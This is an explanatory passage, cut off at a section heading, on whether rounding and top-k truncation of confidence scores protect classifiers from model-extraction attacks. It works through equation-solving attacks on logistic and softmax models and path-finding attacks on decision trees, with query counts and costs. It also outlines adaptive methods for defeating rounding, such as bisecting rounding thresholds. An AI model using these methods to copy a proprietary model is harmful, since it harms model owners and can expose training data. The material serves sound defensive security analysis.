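# How well rounding and top-k truncation of confidence scores protect classifiers from being copied

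## What a prediction service returns and what rounding and top-k remove

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling an e-mail as spam or not spam, or a photograph by the object it shows. Companies often sell access to a classifier while keeping the program itself secret. Customers send inputs over the internet and pay for each query. The service returns the name of a class and usually a confidence score for every class. These scores sum to 1 and serve as estimated probabilities that the input belongs to each class.

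These answers are also useful for copying the classifier. In a model extraction attack, often called "model stealing", an attacker sends inputs to the service, records the outputs, and trains their own model on the input-output pairs. The classifier behind the service is the target model, and the copy is the surrogate model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), lists "victim", "oracle" and "mentor" among the other names for the target, and "substitute", "knockoff", "student" and "clone" among those for the surrogate.

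In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set up models in their own accounts at two cloud services, BigML and Amazon Machine Learning, and copied them so closely that the copy and the original gave the same label on every input tested. Such a copy has several uses. Google then charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so a heavy user could save money by paying for a few thousand answers, building a copy from them and running it for free. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages privately until one gets through. A copy can also reveal information about people whose records were in the training data.

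The attacker in this setting can only send inputs and read answers. They may know what type of model the target is, but they do not have its parameters or training data. This setting excludes attacks that measure the power consumption of the machine running the model.

### One answer in seven forms

Two simple countermeasures change the service's answer without changing the target model. Rounding to r decimals keeps only r digits after the decimal point in each score. Top-k truncation returns scores for only the k most probable classes. Label-only output is more drastic, because the service returns the most probable class without a score, whereas top-1 truncation keeps that class's score. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates the two in its list of what an attacker may see. The list starts with the label alone,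 followed by the label with its score, the top k scores, all scores, and finally the logits (the raw numbers that a classifier converts into probabilities).

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits receives a badly written 4. Here is an invented answer, first in full and then in each reduced form.

| Digit | Full scores | 3 decimals | 2 decimals | 1 decimal | Top 3 | Top 1 | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
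| 0 | 0.00213 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.0 | | | |
| 1 | 0.01874 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.0 | | | |
| 2 | 0.00642 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.0 | | | |
| 3 | 0.00391 | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.0 | | | |
| 4 | 0.61728 | 0.617 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.61728 | 0.61728 | "4" |
| 5 | 0.00856 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.0 | | | |
| 6 | 0.02417 | 0.024 | 0.02 | 0.0 | | | |
| 7 | 0.07163 | 0.072 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.07163 | | |
| 8 | 0.03352 | 0.034 | 0.03 | 0.0 | | | |
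| 9 | 0.21364 | 0.214 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.21364 | | |

Rounding distorts the smallest scores most. In the full answer the 4 is 2.9 times as probable as the 9, and after rounding to one decimal the ratio is 3. The 6 is almost three times as probable as the 5, but both round to zero, so the client can no longer tell them apart. Truncation to the top three keeps those scores exact and deletes the other seven, although the client can still work out the total of the deleted scores (0.09745) by subtracting the top three from 1.

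Because the scores sum to 1, top-1 truncation removes no information from the output of a two-class classifier, such as a spam filter. If the service returns 0.83 for "spam" and withholds the other score, the client can calculate that it is 0.17. Label-only output does remove information, since it returns only the name of the top class. Truncating a ten-class output to the top nine scores also removes nothing, because the client can calculate the tenth.

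Rounding and top-k truncation are also deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query. Random noise is weaker in this respect because an attacker with enough queries can send the same input many times and average the noise away (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *ModelGuard*).

### How much each form can tell an attacker

Counting the different answers each form allows gives a rough comparison. If a service can return M different answers, one answer carries at most log2(M) bits of information. A label among ten classes carries at most log2(10), or about 3.3 bits.

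If scores for ten classes are rounded to one decimal and still sum to 1, they divide ten tenths among the classes. There are C(19, 9) = 92,378 ways to do this, or 16.5 bits. In general, c classes at r decimals allow C(10^r + c − 1, c − 1) answers. The following table applies this formula to ten classes. The truncated rows use scores with three decimals, because without a limit on precision the number of possible answers would be infinite.

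| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 10 | 3.3 |
| Top class with its score, 3 decimals | 9,010 | 13.1 |
| All ten scores, 1 decimal | 92,378 | 16.5 |
| Top three with scores, 3 decimals | about 14 billion | 34 |
| All ten scores, 2 decimals | about 4.3 trillion | 42 |
| All ten scores, 3 decimals | about 2.9 × 10^21 | 71 |

Even when rounded to a single decimal, the scores can carry five times as many bits as the label. The count of 92,378 assumes that the service adjusts the rounded scores until they sum to 1. Scores rounded separately often don't, as in the example, where the one-decimal column sums to 0.9. Separate rounding allows about 767,000 answers, or 19.5 bits.

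These are upper limits, and a real answer can contain far less information. When a classifier gives the top class 0.97, the answer rounded to one decimal is a 1.0 and nine zeros. The attacker learns the label, that the top score was at least 0.95, and hardly anything more. Rounding therefore removes much more information from the answers of a confident classifier than from those of a hesitant one, and the bit count alone is not enough to judge how well rounding protects a classifier. Some bits are also more useful to an attacker than others. Truncation does not hinder an attack that needs only the top class's score, however many of the other nine scores it removes, and neither countermeasure hinders an attack that uses only labels.

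Altering scores hinders an attacker to the extent that the attacker remains uncertain about the originals after seeing the returned scores and knowing how the service altered them. Tang and colleagues, whose defence deliberately alters scores, prove that the attacker's expected squared error in guessing the originals cannot fall below a bound that rises with this uncertainty. They limit the alteration by its L1 distortion, the sum of the absolute differences between original and returned scores, which runs from 0 to 2 when both sets sum to 1. In the example, rounding to three, two and one decimals gives distortions of 0.003, 0.028 and 0.157, and truncation to the top three gives 0.097 if the client reads the blanks as zeros. L1 distortion is a sensible measure of the harm to an honest customer who uses the scores as returned, but a poor measure of what an attacker has lost. If a service halved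 every score, the distortion would be 0.5, yet an attacker who knew this could recover the originals by doubling the returned scores.

### What it means for a countermeasure to work

A countermeasure can succeed by forcing the attacker to send more queries for an equally good copy, or by leaving them with a worse copy for the same number of queries. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, makes the corresponding distinction between an attack's efficiency, measured by the number of queries, and its effectiveness, measured by the quality of the copy.

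A countermeasure that keeps the copy bad at any query budget (the number of inputs that the attacker sends) is worth much more to a defender than one that only increases the number of queries needed. At Google's minimum price in 2016, needing a hundred times as many queries would have raised the bill for a 1,000-query attack from 50 cents to 50 dollars, which might put off a hobbyist but hardly a competitor. An experiment can only show the stronger result if it tries large budgets. Reported budgets may also overstate how many queries an attack needs. As the 2025 review points out, papers tend to report the maximum they allowed, and the attack may have stopped improving well before that.

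There are two main ways to measure the quality of a copy. Surrogate accuracy is the share of test inputs that the surrogate labels correctly. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and target give the same label, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy matters to a thief who wants a working product, while agreement matters to a spammer who tests messages on a copied filter, because a copy that corrects the filter's mistakes would hide the gaps the spammer is looking for.

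A surrogate's accuracy can differ from its rate of agreement with the target. If both models are right on 90% of inputs, they may agree on anywhere from 80% of inputs, if they never err on the same one, to 100%, if they make identical errors. Tramèr and colleagues note that a surrogate can even be more accurate than the target and still match its predictions poorly.

Agreement also depends heavily on the inputs tested, so Tramèr and colleagues report two error rates. Test error is the share of inputs in an ordinary test set that the two models label differently. Uniform error is the same share for inputs drawn uniformly at random from everything the model accepts, and they found that 10,000 such inputs were enough for a stable estimate. For some comparisons, they measure the distance between the two models' scores instead of whether the labels match, computing it as half the sum of the absolute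 differences.

An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how much a copy's agreement with its target can differ between the two kinds of input. They copied a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with full knowledge of the training data and procedure, which no real attacker has. Copies that differed from the target only in the random choices made during training agreed with it on 93.4% of test pictures, but on only 60.2% of uniformly random pixel inputs. The target itself was right about 90% of the time, so these were not bad copies. Agreement of 93% may therefore be about as good as an attacker can get by training a neural network on answers, and the remaining 7% should not be credited to a countermeasure.

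Two of these terms vary in meaning between papers. "Test error" normally means the share of wrong answers against true labels, but in the 2016 paper it means disagreement with the target. The same paper defines "extraction accuracy" as 1 minus this error, which is agreement with the target. Later papers often use the phrase for the copy's accuracy on true labels. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, apparently uses it this way, since it ranks defences by the substitute model's extraction accuracy and attacks by the copy's classification accuracy. A defence that holds "extraction accuracy" to 80% may therefore have limited either the copy's agreement with the target or its accuracy on true labels, depending on the paper. Readers cannot always convert between the measures, because papers do not all report the same ones. The 2025 review covered 47 papers on copying image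 classifiers and found no measure that all of them reported.

### Where the idea of rounding came from

Tramèr and colleagues discuss rounding as a possible countermeasure to copying and note that services already limit precision to some degree (BigML to five decimals, Amazon to 16 significant digits). They credit the idea to a 2015 paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, which considered rounding as a defence against model inversion, the reconstruction of training inputs from a model's answers. In the paper's face recognition example, the attacker knows a person's name, starts from a blank image, and keeps adjusting the pixels to raise the service's score for that name until a face appears.

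"Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures" tested rounding against an attack that reconstructs faces from a classifier's confidence scores. On a classifier that recognized 40 people, the attack produced no recognizable face when scores were rounded to steps of 0.05, and no image at all at steps of 0.1. The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

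The result holds for inversion but does not carry over to copying. The inversion attack changes a pixel very slightly and uses the change in the score to decide which way to adjust it. Coarse rounding makes the two scores equal, so the attacker can't tell which direction is right. Someone copying a model doesn't need to compare nearly identical inputs. They can send inputs that are far apart, whose scores differ by many rounding steps, and each rounded score is still within half a step of the original.

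## Rounding against equation-solving attacks on logistic models

Logistic regression is an easy model to copy, because anyone with a few exact scores can calculate its parameters. The model multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second formula is the sigmoid function. It turns any number z into a score between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when z is 0. The input's label depends on whether z is positive or negative.

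An attacker can invert the sigmoid. If the service returns p, then z = ln(p / (1 − p)), called the logit. The attacker chose the input and so knows x₁ to x_d, but not the weights or the constant β. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 answers determine all of them, provided the equations are linearly independent. This is the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

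For example, an invented model has two features, with weights of 1.2 and −0.8, and a constant of 0.3. Three queries are enough to copy it. The input (0, 0) gives the constant, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give the constant plus one weight. The table shows what the attacker calculates from exact and from rounded scores. Its last row shows the share of inputs on which the copy and the original disagree, if both features are spread evenly from −1 to 1.

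| | Exact | 3 decimals | 2 decimals | 1 decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for (0, 0) | 0.574443 | 0.574 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| Score for (1, 0) | 0.817574 | 0.818 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| Score for (0, 1) | 0.377541 | 0.378 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| Constant | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.405 |
| First weight | 1.200 | 1.205 | 1.234 | 0.981 |
| Second weight | −0.800 | −0.796 | −0.771 | −0.811 |
| Disagreement | 0% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 7.3% |

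Even with one decimal, three queries give a copy that agrees with the original on about 93% of inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues used unrounded scores to copy binary models trained on six data sets with 2 to 112 features. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on every input tested, and their scores differed by less than a billionth. At Google's prices, such an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The cost does not depend on the size of the training set.

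An attacker with fewer than d + 1 exact answers cannot avoid some error. *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (2026) gives a lower bound on that error, proportional to the number of answers still missing.

### Softmax regression and a small neural network

Softmax regression extends the same model to more than two classes. It computes one weighted sum per class, raises e to the power of each sum, and divides each result by their total so that the scores add up to 1. With c classes and d features, it has c(d + 1) parameters. Tramèr and colleagues trained a softmax model on census records from the Adult data set to predict which of five racial groups a person belonged to. The model had 105 features and therefore 530 parameters.

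They solved these equations numerically. The solver starts with arbitrary parameters, computes the scores these would give for the queried inputs, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is the mismatch between the computed and returned scores. For softmax regression with a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor solution. They used the same method on a one-vs-rest model, which has a separate binary model for each class and rescales their scores, and on a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 nodes. A network's loss can have several local minima, and the solver may stop at one that does not match the target.

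| Target, Adult "Race" | Parameters | Queries | Agreement, test inputs | Agreement, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
| | | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| One-vs-rest regression | 530 | 265 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| | | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| | | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| | | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
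| | | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Across all the multiclass data sets, one query per parameter, or 260 on average, was enough to copy the regression models perfectly. Copying the networks with more than 99.9% agreement took 5,410 queries on average, and reaching 100% took about ten times as many.

Softmax regression requires even fewer queries than these figures suggest. Its equations become linear if the attacker subtracts the logarithm of one score from that of another, because the shared total cancels, although Tramèr and colleagues describe them as having no analytic solution. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) uses this step to infer a person's data from a known model, and it works equally well for inferring the model from known data. Each answer then gives an equation for every pair of classes, so d + 1 answers suffice however many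 classes there are, or 106 for the census model. The small error left after 265 queries probably came from the solver, since the answers already contained enough information for an exact copy.

*HE-OFT* (2026) reports results for a larger target, the last layer of a text classifier. The layer takes 768 features from a public language model that the attacker can also run. On tasks with 4, 14 and 77 classes, the attacker can recover the layer exactly from 769 answers with scores. Copying it from labels alone took 16 to 260 times as many queries and reached only 90% agreement.

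The same subtraction can be used to estimate the effect of top-k truncation, which Tramèr and colleagues did not test. If the census service returned only the top two scores, their ratio would still be exact, but each answer would yield one linear equation instead of four. An attacker who used only these ratios would therefore need at least 424 queries instead of 106, and would also have to find inputs for which each class ranks in the top two. The resulting copy would be as exact as one made from all the scores.

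The attack depends on knowing the type of model. With ten times as many queries, a copy of the census model that used a neural network with 1,000 hidden nodes instead of another softmax regression reached 99.5% agreement. Its scores were off by about 0.01, which is more than two-decimal rounding changes any single score.

### The attacks on Amazon

Amazon's service trained logistic models for its customers but did not let them download the models. By default, it converted the inputs to yes-or-no features, with one for each possible value of a category such as occupation and one for each interval of a numeric feature. It chose the intervals so that each held the same number of training records. The attacker had to find the edges of these intervals before writing any equations.

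Tramèr and colleagues found the edges by varying one number at a time and searching for the points where the score changed. They then sent queries that specified only one feature. Amazon set the missing features to zero, so such a query could give an equation with a single unknown. The table shows what each of these perfect copies cost.

| Data set | Queries | Seconds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (synthetic, 2 classes) | 278 | 28 | $0.03 |
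| Iris (flowers, 3 classes) | 644 | 68 | $0.07 |
| Digits (10 classes) | 650 | 70 | $0.07 |
| Adult (census records, 2 classes) | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 |

With the intervals switched off for Digits, the attack used 650 queries, one per parameter. The other query counts also include the search for the interval edges.

Rounding might hinder the search for interval edges more than it hinders solving the equations. The search compares the scores of two nearly identical inputs, as the face reconstruction attack does. If the weights of two neighboring intervals differ by 0.01, crossing the edge between them changes a score by at most 0.0025, and rounding to two decimals usually hides the change. The attacker could repeat the search with different values for the other features until the score falls close to a rounding threshold, but this takes more queries. The 2016 attacks did not face this problem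 because Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

### What rounding does to one equation

Suppose rounding changes a score p by a small error e. The slope of the logit at p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the attacker's value for z is off by about e/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5 the error is multiplied by 4, so with two decimals, where e is at most 0.005, the logit is off by at most about 0.02. The multiplier grows quickly as p approaches 0 or 1. The table gives the range of logits whose scores round to the same value at two decimals, and the width of the range at three decimals for comparison.

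| Returned score | Possible true scores | Possible logits | Width | Width at 3 decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.495 to 0.505 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.80 | 0.795 to 0.805 | 1.36 to 1.42 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 0.895 to 0.905 | 2.14 to 2.25 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 0.95 | 0.945 to 0.955 | 2.84 to 3.06 | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 to 0.995 | 4.18 to 5.29 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.995 to 1 | 5.29 upwards | unlimited | unlimited |

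The last row fails differently because the formula would require dividing by zero. The true score of 0.997 has a logit of 5.81, but the service returns 1.00, so the attacker learns only that z is at least 5.29.

Most of an honest customer's inputs may get confident scores, which lose much of their detail when rounded. But an attacker chooses which inputs to send, and after building a rough first copy of the model, they can calculate which inputs will score near 0.5, where rounding does less damage.

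### Why extra queries help

In the two-feature example, the attacker sent the minimum of three queries, so every rounding error caused an error in the parameters. If the attacker sends more queries, each for a different input, generally no set of parameters fits all the logits exactly, so they look for the best fit. Because some scores were rounded up and others down, the errors partly cancel.

If the rounding errors behave like independent random errors, the error in the fitted parameters falls with the square root of the number of queries, so four times as many queries halve it. Removing one more decimal makes the rounding errors ten times larger, so the attacker would need a hundred times as many queries to regain the same precision. The attacker may not want that precision, however, since the invented model lost only 1.3% agreement at two decimals with no extra queries.

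Answers near 0.5 contribute most to the fit. An answer's contribution is inversely proportional to the square of its error, so one answer at 0.5 contributes as much as about 8 answers at 0.9, 28 at 0.95 or 640 at 0.99. Averaging fails for scores that round to 1.00 or 0.00, because all of their errors go in the same direction. A sensible attacker would drop these answers or use them only as limits on z.

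An attacker who knows the rounding rule can do better than averaging if the model has a numeric feature that they can vary finely. With two decimals, the returned score switches from 0.50 to 0.51 when the true score passes 0.505. The attacker holds the other features fixed, finds two values of the numeric feature on either side of the switch, and keeps halving the gap between them. Twenty queries narrow the gap to a millionth of its original width. The true score there is almost exactly 0.505, which gives the attacker an equation nearly as good as one from an unrounded answer. They repeat the search with different settings of the other features and at more than one of the hundred points where the score switches.

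For a binary model with 41 parameters, this comes to about 820 queries. Rounding would then have multiplied the number of queries by twenty, with almost no loss in the copy's quality. The figure is an estimate, not a measurement, but attacks that rely only on labels already use this kind of search to find the single point where the label switches.

### The rounding experiment

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the equation-solving attack on softmax models with scores rounded to between two and five decimals. They measured how often the copy and the target disagreed on test inputs across all seven of their multiclass data sets. They compared these results with those for copies made from unrounded scores and copies made from labels alone.

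Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect, so BigML's rounding to five decimals gave its customers' models no protection against this attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels alone. Results on random inputs were similar.

The paper shows the size of the effect only in a graph and does not state how many extra queries would make up for two-decimal rounding, so the experiment is better evidence for the ranking than for any particular multiple. On these models, the label-only attack needed about a hundred times as many queries as the attack using unrounded scores. Rounding to two decimals probably increases the number of queries by much less than that.

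It is also not entirely clear how Tramèr and colleagues rounded the scores, because they refer to decimal places in the text but "significant digits" in the graph's caption. The difference can be large for small scores. Rounded to two decimal places, 0.0042 becomes 0.00, but rounded to two significant digits it stays 0.0042, and the attacker can still compare it with other small scores. They probably meant decimal places, since they equate rounding to four and five decimals with what BigML already did. If the caption is right, the experiment tested much milder rounding than it appears to have tested.

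The result is plausible for decimals too, partly because the solver minimizes a loss and can therefore use a score of 0.00, which an attacker who takes logarithms cannot. The zero pushes the copy's score for that class down, and the penalty on large weights limits how far it falls. The attack therefore tolerates rounding fairly well, although nobody designed it to.

The experiment covers a narrow range of models. The largest had 650 parameters, the inputs were short lists of numbers, and the attacker knew the type of model. Tramèr and colleagues also did not test rounding to one decimal, which made the copy of the invented model noticeably worse.

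More importantly, they did not adapt the attack to rounded scores. Their attacker treated each rounded score as exact, and did not choose inputs that score near 0.5 or search for the points where a rounded score switches. The measured effect of rounding is therefore probably larger than a careful attacker would face. Work on neural networks gives some support for this. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), four-decimal rounding cut a recovery score to 0.33, but spacing the probing inputs further apart raised it back to 0.92. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) concludes that limiting precision does not generally prevent recovery of a network's weights.

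### Rounding on a live medical model

Zhao et al. (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, still rate the equation-solving attack as effective against logistic regression and support vector machines (another family of simple classifiers). Tests of rounding against this attack are much rarer, but a recent one involves a public website.

*Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on LORIS, a logistic regression model that uses six facts about a cancer patient to predict whether immunotherapy will work. A US government website offers the model to the public and returns rounded probabilities. These are estimated response rates that rise with the model's score, not the score itself, so the attackers also had to approximately reverse the conversion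 from score to response rate.

They trained a classifier to guess from a model's coefficients which group of patients had supplied the training data, then gave it both the published coefficients of LORIS and the ones they had reconstructed from the website. With the published coefficients, it assigned a probability of 1.000 to the true training group and 0.001 to a group of similar patients the developers had held out for testing. With the reconstructed coefficients, the probabilities were 0.994 and 0.814.

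The coefficients recovered from the website's answers were imprecise enough to make the second group look like training data, but the attackers still identified the first group. It is unclear how much of the imprecision came from rounding and how much from the approximate conversion. The experiment also measures what the coefficients reveal about patients, not how often a copy would agree with LORIS. Still, the attackers extracted usable coefficients from a model in public use despite its rounding.

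Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also tried much coarser outputs. They reduced a logistic model's outputs to 2, 6 or 10 levels, built a replacement model from these, and reconstructed coefficients from the replacement. The attack on training data was then right 75%, 80% and 81% of the time, respectively, compared with at least 93% for unprotected models and 50% for guessing. Coarser outputs clearly helped, but the improvement can't be attributed entirely to them because the replacement model also adds errors.

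### Where the rounding result may not carry over

Oliynyk and colleagues describe an equation-solving attack on support vector regression, which returns a quantity such as a price instead of a probability. Its linear form has no sigmoid to invert, so a rounding error of 0.005 in the answer stays an error of 0.005 in the equation, whatever the input. Rounding protects a logistic model when its answers are confident, but linear support vector regression has no equivalent answers.

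Copying a kernel logistic regression model can also expose its training data. The model scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples, so the unknowns in the equations include the examples themselves. Tramèr and colleagues attacked such a model with 20 stored images of handwritten digits. They solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns and recovered recognizable versions of individual images. They did not repeat the attack with rounded scores, so it is unknown whether rounding would blur the recovered images or only require more equations.

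The equation-solving attack also casts doubt on rounding's success against face reconstruction. An attacker can first copy the face recognition model and then reconstruct faces from the copy, which returns scores at full precision. Tramèr and colleagues did this with unrounded scores. Their copy's scores were off by roughly 0.001, and the faces reconstructed from it looked the same as those from the original model. Making the copy took 41,216 queries, while reconstructing all 40 people directly through the service would have taken about 800,000. The 2015 defence blocks only direct reconstruction, though no one has tested whether a copy made from scores rounded to steps of 0.05 would be good enough to reconstruct faces.

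Finally, a service may reveal its parameters through its explanations rather than its scores. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) studies services that explain a decision with a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have reversed it, such as the extra income that would have secured a loan. For a linear model, when distance is measured in a straight line, that change points in the same direction as the weights. A single exact counterfactual therefore reveals a point on the boundary between the two labels and, up to a common factor, all the weights. This is enough to reproduce every label without using any scores.

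## Rounding against path-finding attacks on decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. Each internal node tests one feature, for example whether a person's income exceeds 30,000, and the result determines which branch the input follows. The input ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score, so all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and score.

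Solving equations doesn't help an attacker copy a decision tree. The score depends on the training records at the leaf, so unlike a logistic model's score, it stays constant until the input crosses a threshold, then jumps. The attacker therefore can't tell from an answer how close the input was to a threshold or which features the tree tested. They also can't list the unknowns, because they don't know how many nodes the tree has.

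Tramèr and colleagues used each leaf's label and constant score together as an identifier for that leaf. If one leaf returns "good risk, 0.86214" and another "good risk, 0.79310", the attacker can tell which of the two an input reached. In their path-finding attack, the attacker changes one feature at a time and checks whether the identifier changes.

### Searching the tree

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the attack with a small tree over two features, Size (from 0 to 100) and Color. The attacker sends a red input of Size 50, which reaches leaf 2, and then looks for the conditions an input must meet to reach that leaf.

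For a numeric feature, the attacker runs a line search. They keep the color red, send Sizes 0 and 100, and reach leaves 1 and 5. The identifiers differ, so the tree must test Size. They then halve the interval repeatedly and find that leaf 1 covers sizes up to 40, leaf 2 covers sizes above 40 and up to 60, and leaf 5 covers the rest. Finding one threshold to within 0.001 takes about 17 queries.

For a categorical feature, the attacker tries every value, a step called the category split. With Size held at 50, only red leads to leaf 2. Blue and green each lead to a different leaf, and yellow and orange share one. The attacker now knows the conditions for leaf 2 and has an input for each of the other leaves found so far. They repeat the search from each of these inputs until they find no new leaves.

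For a tree with m leaves, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to

m × (d₁k + d₂m log₂(b/ε))

where d₁ is the number of categorical features with k values each, d₂ is the number of numeric features with range b, and ε is the precision of the line search.

The attack provably finds every leaf if each leaf has a different identifier and no numeric interval between splits is narrower than ε. Suppose it missed a leaf. Of the leaves it found, take the one whose path from the root shares the most nodes with the missed leaf's path. At the node where the two paths separate, the attacker's search on the tested feature must have found some leaf on the missed leaf's branch. That leaf shares even more of its path with the missed leaf, which is a contradiction. The argument fails if two leaves on different branches have the same identifier, because the search may then not detect the split.

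### Sending incomplete inputs

BigML also accepted inputs with some features left blank. An input stopped at the first node that tested a blank feature, and the service returned that node's label and score. The reply also had a "fields" entry, which listed every feature that appeared in the input or on the path through the tree. If an attacker sends a completely blank input and the entry lists Size, the root must test Size.

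The attacker can then run a line search on Size with Color still blank to find the root's threshold, and continue down each branch in the same way. This top-down variant copies the tree one layer at a time. It saves queries because the attacker searches only the feature that a node tests, whereas the basic algorithm searches every feature at every leaf.

### Results on BigML's trees

Tramèr and colleagues downloaded eight public trees that BigML users had trained, queried them locally, and discarded any information that the online service would not have returned. Six are classification trees, which predict things like a taxpayer's state, how a person likes their steak, or whether Gmail would mark a message as important. The last two in the table are regression trees, which predict a number. Each agreement column gives the figure for test inputs first and random inputs second.

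| Tree | Leaves | Unique identifiers | Queries, basic | Agreement, basic | Queries, top-down | Agreement, top-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% / 100% | 29,609 | 100% / 100% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% / 86.40% | 4,013 | 100% / 100% |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98% / 99.61% | 2,752 | 100% / 99.65% |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13% / 99.90% | 4,081 | 99.81% / 99.99% |
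| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% / 100% | 21,808 | 99.70% / 100% |
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% / 100% | 1,150 | 100% / 100% |
| Medical Cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100% / 100% | 1,788 | 100% / 100% |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% / 100% | 7,390 | 100% / 100% |

Both variants perfectly copied every tree whose leaves had unique identifiers. When leaves shared identifiers, the basic algorithm did worse, especially on the Steak Survey tree, where it reached only a fraction of the leaves. The top-down variant was more accurate on these trees and needed fewer queries on all but one of the eight trees.

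They also attacked a tree through BigML's online service. They trained the tree on the German Credit data, which rates loan applicants as good or bad risks, offered it for paid queries, and copied it from a second account. BigML's public gallery gave them the number, types and ranges of the features. The top-down variant recovered all the paths with 1,150 queries in 631 seconds, and the basic algorithm did so with 1,722 queries in 1,030 seconds. Most of this time was spent waiting for replies. At BigML's minimum rates, 1,150 queries would have cost between $0.12 and $5.75, depending on the customer's subscription, although an owner could charge more.

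A copy that reproduces every label may still lack some of the original's structure. As Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *BarkBeetle*, if a path first tests whether a feature is below 9 and later whether it is below 6, the path-finding attack finds only the stricter condition. The missing condition matters to someone studying the tree's design, but it doesn't affect how often the copy's labels match the original's.

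### How rounding hides a split

Suppose leaves 1, 2 and 5 of the small tree all have the same label and the invented scores below.

| Size of the red input | Leaf | Full score | 4 decimals | 3 decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.86173 | 0.8617 | 0.862 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.86214 | 0.8621 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.91380 | 0.9138 | 0.914 |

The line search still finds both thresholds when scores are rounded to four decimals. Rounding to three gives leaves 1 and 2 the same identifier, so the attacker finds the threshold at 60 but misses the one at 40, and concludes that a single leaf covers all red inputs up to Size 60.

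More queries within the two leaves would not help. Every input in either leaf returns 0.862, so the rounding errors don't average out as they do for a logistic model.

The missed split makes the copy less accurate only if it leaves parts of the tree unexplored, because leaves can only collide if they have the same label. Suppose the tree also tests Weight, but only for inputs up to Size 40, and gives heavy ones a different label. The attacker tests Weight at Size 50, sees no change, and never tries it at a smaller size. The copy then mislabels all small, heavy, red inputs.

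The attacker may still find the hidden part another way. If the tree ignores color at small sizes, a blue input also ends at leaf 1 when the attacker lowers its Size to 0. The answer matches the one from leaf 2, but the attacker has already recorded that leaf 2 accepts only red inputs. They can therefore tell that two leaves share an identifier and start a new search from the blue input. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this check for duplicate identifiers.

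### The rounding experiment on trees

BigML already rounded its scores to five decimals, so Tramèr and colleagues repeated the top-down attack on the classification trees with scores rounded to fewer decimals. The attacks on the IRS Tax Patterns and Email Importance trees were as successful as before until the scores had only two decimals. For the other four classification trees, they report that rounding to three or four decimals "severely undermines" the attack.

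Rounding the confidence scores had no effect on the attacks against the two regression trees. A regression tree returns a predicted number, such as a medical charge, and in both trees this number was different for every leaf, so the attacker could identify the leaf from the prediction alone. A service could round the predictions too, but this would make them less useful to honest customers.

Rounding therefore seems to protect some classification trees better than it protects softmax models, for which rounding to four decimals made no difference. But the paper gives no agreement figures or query counts for the rounded trees, so a "severely undermined" attack could mean a copy with 95% agreement or one with 60%. It is also unclear whether rounding to four decimals protected all four trees or some needed rounding to three.

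### Do collisions explain the result?

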